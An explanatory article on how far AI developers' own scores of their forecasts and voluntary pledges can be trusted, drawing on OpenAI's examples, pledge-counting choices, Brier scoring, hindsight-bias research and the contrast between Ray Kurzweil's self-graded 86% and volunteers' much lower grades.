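# How reliable are AI developers' own scores of their predictions and safety pledges?

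## What it takes to score a forecast or a pledge

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publicly make forecasts, which state that something will happen by a certain time, and pledges, which are promises to do or refrain from something when no law requires it. When the date arrives, the company often announces how things turned out. A verdict from whoever made the statement is a self-score, and a verdict from anyone else is an outside score. Users, investors, insurers and lawmakers have reason to ask how sound these verdicts are, since the companies hold much of the evidence.

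OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has supplied a handy example of each. In the autumn of 2025 it announced the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal reached, "according to our measurements". (A goal is a little weaker than a forecast, but this one had a date and an outcome, and OpenAI scored it as a hit.)

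OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), dated 16 September, promised parental controls for ChatGPT by the end of the month and listed what they would do. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the launch on 29 September. Pledges are rarely this clear, but scoring this one still takes two small decisions. The company's launch message, quoted by the family entertainment site Movieguide, said the controls were arriving "on web, mobile soon", so a scorer must decide whether a web-only launch met the deadline. The original list said parents could disable "memory and chat history", but the launch announcement describes a switch for memory and does not mention chat history, so the scorer must also decide whether that omission matters. Most scorers would still call the pledge kept.

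### Who does the scoring

An AI developer knows the most about its own forecasts and pledges, but it also has the most reason to score them generously. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes such self-assessment as companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries.

A company can also pay an outsider to do the scoring, or give one access. The outsider may see internal documents and unreleased systems, but usually under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how such assessments differ. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they placed the best existing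 practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the case for more auditing but are also likely to know what the contracts look like.

Journalists, academics and nonprofits mostly work from public evidence. They are free to publish what they like, but they cannot tell from a company's report whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

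The remaining candidates are regulators, who have legal powers that the others lack. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) expected that regulators might one day have to judge safety frameworks (*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*). These are published policies in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. How hard they are to judge depends on the law. If the law prescribes a particular framework, the regulator checks compliance. If it requires only that risk stay acceptable, the regulator has to decide whether the company's own framework achieves this, which takes skills that regulators would need time to build.

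### Where the scorer has a choice

The scorer must decide which items count, how to read their wording, what evidence to accept, whether lateness matters, and how to treat items that the company changed or never reported on. Each of these decisions can change the result.

Before anyone can score a set of pledges, someone has to decide which statements count as pledges. Political scientists have studied this problem more carefully than anyone in AI. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, examined 18,743 pledges from 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could show whether the party had done what it said. A promise of "fair treatment for all" fails that test. When nine researchers separately marked the pledges in part of one Canadian manifesto, pairs of them agreed 74% of the time on average. When seven researchers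 judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges, they agreed 93% of the time. The second figure is somewhat inflated because all seven worked from a file of evidence that one colleague had already assembled. Still, it looks harder to agree on what counts as a pledge than on whether a pledge was fulfilled.

A score also depends on which pledges are counted. Governing parties in that study at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges. But 755 of the 8,547 pledges were promises to leave something as it was, and parties fulfilled 89% of those. Without them, the rate drops to 56%. A company that added pledges to do things it already does would raise its score in the same way, and the more it added, the more the score would rise.

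Grouping predictions has a similar effect on the score. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress, and its creators later checked its early predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put real progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace when it averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. To their credit, the creators preferred the lower range, but all these figures came from the same predictions and events.

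A score also depends on how the scorer interprets the wording. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is reasonable, but it appears in the same post as the verdict, and someone who had pictured an intern able to work alone all summer would have set a harder test. The usual remedy is to fix resolution criteria, the rules for what evidence would make a forecast right or a pledge kept, before anyone knows the outcome. Without them, the scorer interprets the words afterwards, when hindsight bias (the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was) can affect the interpretation. Sometimes no interpretation is obviously right. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the wording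 of those 2023 pledges was often too vague to show what would satisfy them.

The main choice about evidence is whether to count results or effort. PolitiFact's *The Obameter* rated 533 promises by Barack Obama on outcomes alone, so a promise that Congress blocked counted as broken. A company scoring its own pledge to strengthen security, for example, may prefer to count the people it hired. The scorer must also decide whose measurements to trust. OpenAI's verdict on its research intern draws on internal data about how its staff use AI agents, and outsiders cannot inspect that data.

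Scorers disagree about how to treat forecasts that come true late. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, forecast in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It recorded a miss, although the forecast came true later. The State of AI Report defends this strictness: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." Companies can also move the date. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug developer, aimed to have its first treatments in clinical trials by the end of 2025 and then by the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its programmes as on their way towards trials, so it had missed the original date but could still meet the new one.

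The remaining difficulty is how to score items with no clear outcome. In January 2026 Donald Trump told an audience that he had kept all his promises. *Trump says he's kept all of his campaign promises* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) reported that PolitiFact, which was following 75 of them, rated about 19% as kept, one as broken and three as compromises. The other three-quarters were "in the works" or "stalled". Leaving those out would raise the share kept to about 14 out of 18, or 78%. PolitiFact includes them, and when a president's term ends it rates every promise as kept, broken or compromise, according to the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025). AI companies have no terms of office, so there is no set time for a final rating of a pledge without a date.

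Undisclosed pledges, where no public evidence shows whether the company kept its word, are hard to score fairly. Counting them as missed may penalize a company that did the work without publicizing it, but leaving them out rewards companies for not disclosing. Replaced pledges are similarly difficult. The new version may well be better, but if scorers ignore any pledge rewritten before its due date, a company that expects to miss a pledge can avoid a bad score by rewriting it.

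Scorers can modestly improve a scorecard by keeping unresolved items on the list and saying in advance what would settle them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's grading of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the approach of human-level AI, left two of eight predictions open and marked two more as too early to grade. It also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict.

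### Ten pledges, four scores

Suppose a company made ten pledges. It kept four, partly kept two and missed two. It replaced one before its deadline, and it has disclosed nothing about the tenth.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only fully kept pledges earn credit | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Partly kept pledges earn half credit | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| Half credit, without the replaced and undisclosed pledges | 5 ÷ 8 | 62.5% |
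| Partly kept counts as kept, without the replaced and undisclosed pledges | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |

The company can announce 75% and a critic 40% without either getting a fact wrong, even though they agree on the ten items and the mark for each. Most of the choices described above did not contribute to this gap.

Scores for real records vary just as widely, depending on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report made ten forecasts in 2025 and graded two as hits, five as partials and three as misses. That is 20% if only hits count, 45% with half credit for partials (the figure in its table of results) and 70% if partials count as hits. Over all 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018, the three scores are 48%, 57% and 67%, a much narrower range, because partials are rarer in the earlier years. The report publishes the full tally, so readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. There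 is no standard rule. Thomson and colleagues use the most generous one for their headline result, counting pledges that parties fulfilled "at least partially", and PolitiFact gives full credit for a promise that a president "largely fulfilled".

### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasters can avoid part of this trouble by giving a probability. The standard way to grade such forecasts comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he worried about forecasters "playing the system" by predicting whatever would earn a good mark rather than what they believed.

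In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens and 60% to an event that does not. The first forecast costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the second costs (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and the average is 0.185. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.37 here.)

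Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces f, the expected penalty is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on f, and the first is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% but announces 100% to sound decisive expects a penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

A company that calls an event "likely" can claim success if it happens and point to the hedge if it doesn't. If the company instead gives a probability, such as 60%, the Brier score sets the penalty for being wrong in advance, so the scorer can't decide afterward how much credit the forecast deserves.

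The formula leaves most of the other choices open. Somebody still has to decide whether o is 1 or 0, and that depends on wording, evidence and dates. If a lenient scorer rules that the second event in the example did happen, the score improves from 0.185 to 0.085, a bigger change than most forecasters could achieve by forecasting better. The formula also doesn't specify which forecasts belong in the set or account for how hard they were. Difficulty matters because a score means little without something to compare it to. In Brier's own illustration, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, while giving a 30% chance of rain every time, which is how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. Forecasts about AI seldom have a rate like that to compare against.

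A more basic limit is that the score needs a probability. When OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern goal, it did not mention ever having given the goal a probability. Pledges do not come with probabilities, so they are still scored by counting, as in the table.

### Kept, worth making, safe

Scores often conflate three questions: whether a company kept its promise, whether the promise was worth making, and whether the company is safe. The parental controls show that these questions can have very different answers.

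OpenAI kept the promise on time, but conceded at the launch that its guardrails were "not foolproof". The Family Online Safety Institute soon tested them with a simulated teenager's account. Its report, *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, found that some safeguards worked as intended, but also found delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and weak age checks. Movieguide pointed out that a teenager could get around the controls by opening a new account.

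It is less clear that the promise was worth making. A year later, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argued, mainly from experience with social media, that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. If that is right, OpenAI could have fully kept its pledge and changed little for most teenagers.

On safety, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall less than four weeks after the launch. In November it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support, according to its later assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI had consulted Common Sense Media on the controls, and the launch announcement quotes one of the organisation's directors calling them "a good starting point". Both judgements can be right, because a product can gain a good feature and still be risky. These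 ratings cover only the product. The company's safety also depends on things like how it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally.

Alaga and colleagues build this separation into their rubric. One group of criteria covers whether a safety framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, another covers whether the company will follow it, and a third covers whether outsiders can check either. The second group includes how difficult the commitments are to meet, so a framework can score well there by requiring very little. A company that cares only about its percentage of kept pledges should therefore promise small things, and one that attempts something hard and falls short may look worse despite having done more. Grading the quality of promises would correct for this, but Alaga and colleagues admit that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively.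 Different graders may therefore give different marks, whereas they could much more easily agree on whether a feature launched by 30 September.

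## Experiments on hindsight bias and on judging one's own forecasts

Anyone who scores a forecast after its date has passed already knows how things turned out. Psychologists have been measuring how this knowledge affects people's judgement since the early 1970s, when Baruch Fischhoff ran experiments on students in Israel. The results apply only partly to AI companies, because the students had no product to sell or reputation to protect.

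### When people know the ending

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It left out the outcome and listed four possibilities, including a British victory and a Gurkha victory. One group of students estimated how likely each outcome had been. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four reported outcomes were false.

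Students who heard no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who heard that the British had won gave it 57%. Hearing that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In one class, students rated the relevance of a detail in the account, that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", on a seven-point scale. Those who had heard of a British victory rated it 5.8, and those who had heard of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1.

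A higher estimate can be reasonable, because someone who learns that the British won has learned something about the two armies. Fischhoff accepted this, so in a second experiment he told students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not a statistically significant change from 10.8 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending. Knowing the ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points. An outside scorer faces much the same task when judging what a company should have foreseen.

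### Remembering one's own forecasts

The experiment closest to self-scoring concerns Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Some time after the trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to repeat their original probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students also marked which events they believed had happened.

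For events that they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% among students who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% among those who did so after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened. For those events, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

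These percentages count people, so they don't show how far the memories moved. For events that students believed had happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

By this line, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would typically remember having given it about 65%. Under the Brier score, a 30% forecast of something that happens costs 0.49 and a 65% forecast costs 0.12, so the student would come away with a much better record than the real one. (The line is rough, since some of the points behind it rest on five or fewer judgements.)

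The students also remembered fewer surprises than their forecasts had produced. They reported that a tenth of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people who forget their surprises in this way have less reason to improve.

Making a forecast did little to protect the students from hindsight bias. Others who had made no forecasts, and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed the bias about as often. However, the researchers had kept the original answers, so the students could not look them up. People can look up a forecast on a company's website, but this only helps if someone goes back and reads it.

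People who follow a field for a year may misremember their forecasts about it, even if they haven't learned whether those forecasts were right. Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people misremembered their estimates after learning the true values for other items of the same kind, according to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of their work. The same people also got better at estimating new cases, which suggests that some hindsight bias is a by-product of learning.

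### How large and how reliable the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it. The figure would be 50% if there were no effect, and it was slightly over 70% in Fischhoff's first experiment.

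In an earlier meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies. They called the effect small, but their correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations for groups of equal size, which is close to the later figure.

Both meta-analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Forecasts about AI concern real events that people care about, so the laboratory average may overstate the bias for these forecasts.

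Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science project, records three attempts in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians in a preregistered study and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found an effect of 0.12. The third attempt also failed, but its subject is so similar to Seda and colleagues' that the two may share a sample.

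So many studies have found hindsight bias that it is unlikely to be an illusion. But its size varies so much that correcting a company's self-score by a fixed amount would be a mistake.

### What a written record leaves open

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three components. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). They acknowledge that evidence for separating the three is still sparse, but the division is useful here because a written forecast affects each component differently.

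Writing a forecast down largely prevents memory distortion, at least for the part that was written. If a company published a probability of 30%, its staff can't easily remember it as 65%, but they may still misremember what they meant by the forecast. For example, OpenAI staff may have to rely on memory, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did, to say what they pictured when the company set its research-intern goal.

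The sense that an outcome was inevitable remains in full, because it concerns the event and not the forecast. It grows when people find a neat causal explanation for the event, and Roese and Vohs note that a surprising outcome can also strengthen it once someone has explained the surprise. A company that explains why its technology was bound to succeed may honestly no longer recognize how uncertain the project once looked.

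A written record also does little to reduce people's sense that an outcome was foreseeable, and a correct forecast may even strengthen it. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells (2005) in which people watched a video about a couple and then guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who were told they had guessed correctly were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and had good grounds for their guess. They also rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. Similarly, one successful forecast may lead a company and its audience to trust its other forecasts more than they should.

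People's judgments of whether an outcome was foreseeable also depend on who gets the blame. After a bad outcome, people who felt in control tend to say that they could not have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. One explanation is that each answer flatters the person who gives it. Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias about his 1999 election defeat than those who had opposed him. PsyPost's *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden's win* reports a similar result for the 2020 US election, from a study by Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024). If this explanation is right, a company that misses a safety pledge will tend to call the obstacle unforeseeable, and its critics will tend to call it obvious.

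### How experts defended failed forecasts

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded experts' forecasts for years, so he did not have to rely on their memories of what they had predicted. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, puts the total at some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing.

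The experts were also too confident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, the average penalty for such forecasts is (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time.

When their forecasts failed, many experts argued that they had not really been wrong. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises three of the defences in Tetlock's 2005 book as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". "Off on timing" meant that the expert still expected the event to happen, and "close call" that it nearly had. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds a fourth defence, the "right mistake", which was that the forecast was wrong but erred on the side of caution. Collins also notes that experts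 who began the study confident in their abilities sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end.

Some of these defences are surely correct, because near misses do happen and a forecast that comes true a year late is better than one that never does. But the experts applied them selectively. They often asked for credit when their own predictions nearly came true, but hardly any wanted to give others the same credit.

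Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for the defences. The forecasters he called hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea, had done worse than the foxes, who draw on many, and the adjustments did not close the gap. This suggests testing any excuse by granting it to every forecaster and seeing whether the ranking changes. The same test would suit the futurist Ray Kurzweil's defence that some of his forecasts were only slightly off on timing.

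A scorer who counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss, as the State of AI Report does, rules out the defence of being right but early. The defence that conditions have changed is harder to deal with. A company may have a good reason to say that it made a pledge in different circumstances, but this defence is much more convincing if the pledge named those circumstances.

### Professionals and money

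There is only weak evidence that professionals with money at stake learn to avoid hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the task well, but Roese and Vohs report that the 2004 meta-analysis, which used a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias.

Biais and Weber (2009) found that investment bankers who showed more hindsight bias earned less, according to Roese and Vohs. This is a correlation, so the bias may have made the bankers worse at their jobs, for example by keeping them from noticing how often markets surprised them, or some other trait may explain both. Working in a business that rewards good judgement had not removed the bias.

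The result suggests that people can lose out by flattering themselves. A company has a commercial reason to announce a generous score, but it also has a reason to keep an honest one for its own planning. If it keeps both, the private score would be more informative, but outsiders seldom see it.

### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect", though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work.

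The best-supported technique for reducing hindsight bias is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how outcomes that did not happen could have happened. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1988) in which clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and several candidate diagnoses, and then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

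In several experiments, people who had to think of ten ways things could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. This is probably because ten are hard to find, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore advise thinking of only two or three alternatives.

How much of the bias this removes is unclear. Roese and Vohs call the technique consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that did not. Both can be true if the average combines a technique that works with others that don't, such as warnings. Nobody has shown that a debriefing exercise would make a company's self-score reliable.

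Many scientists now preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and methods before they see the results, partly in the hope of avoiding hindsight bias. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. Their answers had almost no relation to whether they had preregistered (a correlation of −0.01). This suggests that writing down a prediction may not change how obvious the result later seems to the person who made the prediction. However, the researchers had chosen for themselves whether to preregister, and the survey did not compare their impressions with earlier forecasts.

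The main benefit of a record is that other people can check it. Recording a probability also removes any error in recalling it, as long as the scorer looks it up. Recording the reasons for a forecast helps too, because people would otherwise have to reconstruct them.

### Companies and their critics

A published forecast is therefore less likely to be misremembered than the students' predictions were, but a scorer can still reinterpret its wording. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anyone scoring that forecast later has to decide whose code he meant. A scorer who knows that it came true in one place and not in another will find it hard to choose a reading without thinking of the result.

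Companies also have a motive that participants in the experiments lacked, because a good record can attract customers and investors and give a company more influence over policy. Laboratory studies don't show how much such a motive adds to the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought that the bias came mainly from how people process information rather than from what they want to believe, but their conclusion concerns honest errors. A company can also deliberately make each of the scorer's choices in its own favour. Outsiders may be unable to tell a verdict that staff sincerely reached in hindsight from one that a communications team selected. A generous self-score is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and it may be inaccurate even if the people who produced it were sincere.

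The experiments also tested individuals, whereas a company's verdict usually involves many people. Colleagues who remember the original plan differently could correct one another, or they could settle on the version that suits them all. Seeing old drafts and internal messages would help a scorer tell which had happened, if the company allowed it.

Outside critics know the outcome too. This matters little when they check whether a company published a document by a certain date, but much more when they judge whether it should have foreseen a problem. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) discusses an earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012, a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Bernstein suspects that hindsight made the quake look more predictable to the court than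 it had been. An appeals court cleared the scientists two years later.

A critic who reads, after an accident, the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) may likewise find a paragraph that looks like a prediction of it. Before treating the paragraph as a missed warning, the critic should check how many similar paragraphs, in that card and others, were not followed by an accident.

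Hindsight can also make critics judge successful forecasts too harshly. The students in Fischhoff's experiments overestimated how likely the reported outcome had looked to people who did not know it, and a critic who does the same will think that a bold forecast was easy. The best protection is to check what other forecasters predicted at the time. If most of them gave the event a 20% chance, a company that gave it 70% deserves credit, even if the event looks obvious now.

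## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and other self-graded records

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and entrepreneur. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critical article by the science journalist John Rennie, credits him with the first scanner that could read any typeface, a reading machine for the blind and widely used speech recognition systems. He was a director of engineering at Google when Fortune (2017) interviewed him. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* forecast life in 2009, 2019 and later years. Both Kurzweil and outsiders graded the forecasts for 2009, so their scores can be compared.

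### How Kurzweil reached 86%

Kurzweil announced his first count in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 forecasts for that year. He considered 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That made 102 out of 108, or 94%.

In October, Kurzweil (2010) published his grades item by item in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He now counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in the original book, and marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The 86% figure is the share he marked as correct or essentially correct (127 ÷ 147).

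The longer list had 26 more correct forecasts than the January count, 14 more partially correct ones, and the same number of wrong ones. His score fell by eight points, although the book and the year were the same. Counting partially correct forecasts as hits would have given him 98% instead of 86%, and counting only the fully correct ones would have given him 78%.

Kurzweil marked three forecasts as wrong. He had predicted that people would create most text by speaking, that cars would steer themselves on "intelligent roads", and that a company in the north-western United States, by which he meant Microsoft, would be worth a trillion dollars. He noted that PetroChina, which is based in Beijing, had briefly passed a trillion dollars, but he still counted the last forecast as a miss.

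Other people then repeated the figure less carefully. The 147 predictions all came from one book and concerned one year, but Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis describing them as the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". Diamandis had an interest in Kurzweil's record because the two had founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training on fast-moving technologies and sold itself partly on that record.

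### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, reported the most thorough outside assessment in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He had first graded ten of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 himself, chosen at random, and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. To avoid relying on a single judge, he then looked for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on Reddit's futurology forum.

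A companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, describes the method. Armstrong split the forecasts into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each of the nine received the statements in a different random order and assessed between 10 and all 172 of them, which produced 531 assessments. The possible ratings were true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

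Some instructions helped Kurzweil. The volunteers gave him two extra years, until 2011, and could not mark a statement down for being obvious. Other instructions were strict, requiring volunteers to decide what a word like "routinely" would have meant to them in 1999 and not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's test of a prediction was whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

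A separate group graded the statements on Youtopia, a website that gave volunteers points for good works. They could choose which statements to assess, and their instructions did not tell them to judge each one separately from the statements around it. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts about 2019, which he split into 105 statements. 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments.

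| Grader | Year forecast | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

(The volunteers' "weakly true" and "weakly false" verdicts are in the "right" and "wrong" columns. The middle column holds Kurzweil's "partially correct" grades and the volunteers' "cannot decide" verdicts.)

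Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The evidence for the poor self-assessment is stronger than the evidence that his forecasts were acceptable. Armstrong thought that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, but readers asked what the chance rate was, and nobody has a good way to calculate one for forecasts this varied.

The outside scores for 2009 range from 30% to Armstrong's own 50%, all far below 86%. Forbes journalist Alex Knapp, working separately, also found most of the 2009 forecasts wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

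For the 2019 statements, Armstrong measured how closely the volunteers agreed. He numbered the verdicts from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone chose the same verdict, about 1.4 if they spread evenly over all five, and 2 if half chose "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, which is moderate agreement. The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all of them about lifelike virtual contact with other people, and were not unanimous on any others.

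The volunteers disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, on the claim that computation would be so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". They also had to decide how rare "rarely" is and for whom it would be an issue, so better data on computer ownership would not have settled the disagreement.

### Three forecasts that people scored differently

Kurzweil forecast that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He marked this correct because manufacturers already used stacking for most image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. Rennie disagreed in IEEE Spectrum, describing 3-D chips as "very much a niche product". They hardly differed on the facts. Kurzweil cited a projection that one important type of 3-D chip would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, and Rennie cited a similar figure for chips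 other than memory. Kurzweil took "commonly used" to mean common in some kinds of product, while Rennie took it to mean common among chips in general. Rennie's reading seems more natural, and someone who had invested in 1999 based on that reading would have been disappointed.

Kurzweil also forecast that students of all ages would typically have their own computer, "a thin tablet-like device weighing under a pound" with a very sharp display, and he marked this essentially correct. As evidence, he cited smartphones that weighed less than a pound; the new iPad, which had a suitable display but weighed a pound and a half; and a survey in which 97% of American undergraduates owned a computer. Each part of the forecast was true of some device, but he did not show that students typically owned a single device that met the whole description. Armstrong looked for one that did, settled on the smartphone,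 found that fewer than half of American teenagers had one in 2011, and rated the forecast weakly false.

The passage Armstrong graded was also longer. It went on to say that students would mainly use their computers by voice and with a pencil-like pointer, create most text by speaking, and get learning materials wirelessly. Kurzweil graded these as three separate forecasts and marked them partially correct, wrong and correct, in that order. He therefore counted two hits, a partial and a miss in a passage that Armstrong graded as one weak miss.

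In the third example, the grade depends on the choice of evidence. Kurzweil forecast that the size of the "underclass" would appear stable, and marked this correct mainly because the average US poverty rate had fallen only slightly, from 13.75% in the 1990s to 12.52% in the 2000s. Armstrong pointed out that the underclass had grown if measured by relative income but shrunk if measured by education. He found the whole forecast, which also covered public assistance, impossible to classify. Kurzweil's measure is reasonable, but so are the others, and he did not specify one in the book. Even the poverty rate looks less stable without the ten-year averages. It averaged about 12% in the first half of the 2000s and had reached 14.3% by 2009.

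Kurzweil's grades were not always consistent with each other either. The book said twice, in slightly different words, that people would create most text by speaking. He marked one version partially correct and the other wrong, although both also said, correctly, that keyboards would still be in use. He gave "correct" to one forecast about machines that translate speech and "essentially correct" to another, citing the same iPhone app for both. Given this inconsistency in one person's grading, a difference of a few points between two scores means little, but a difference of 40 points needs another explanation.

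### Is the comparison fair?

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures. One critic had listed five of his 147 forecasts as false and only three as accurate. His complaint was fair for much of the criticism he had received, including Anissimov's list of seven, but it does not apply to Armstrong's exercise, which covered the whole set.

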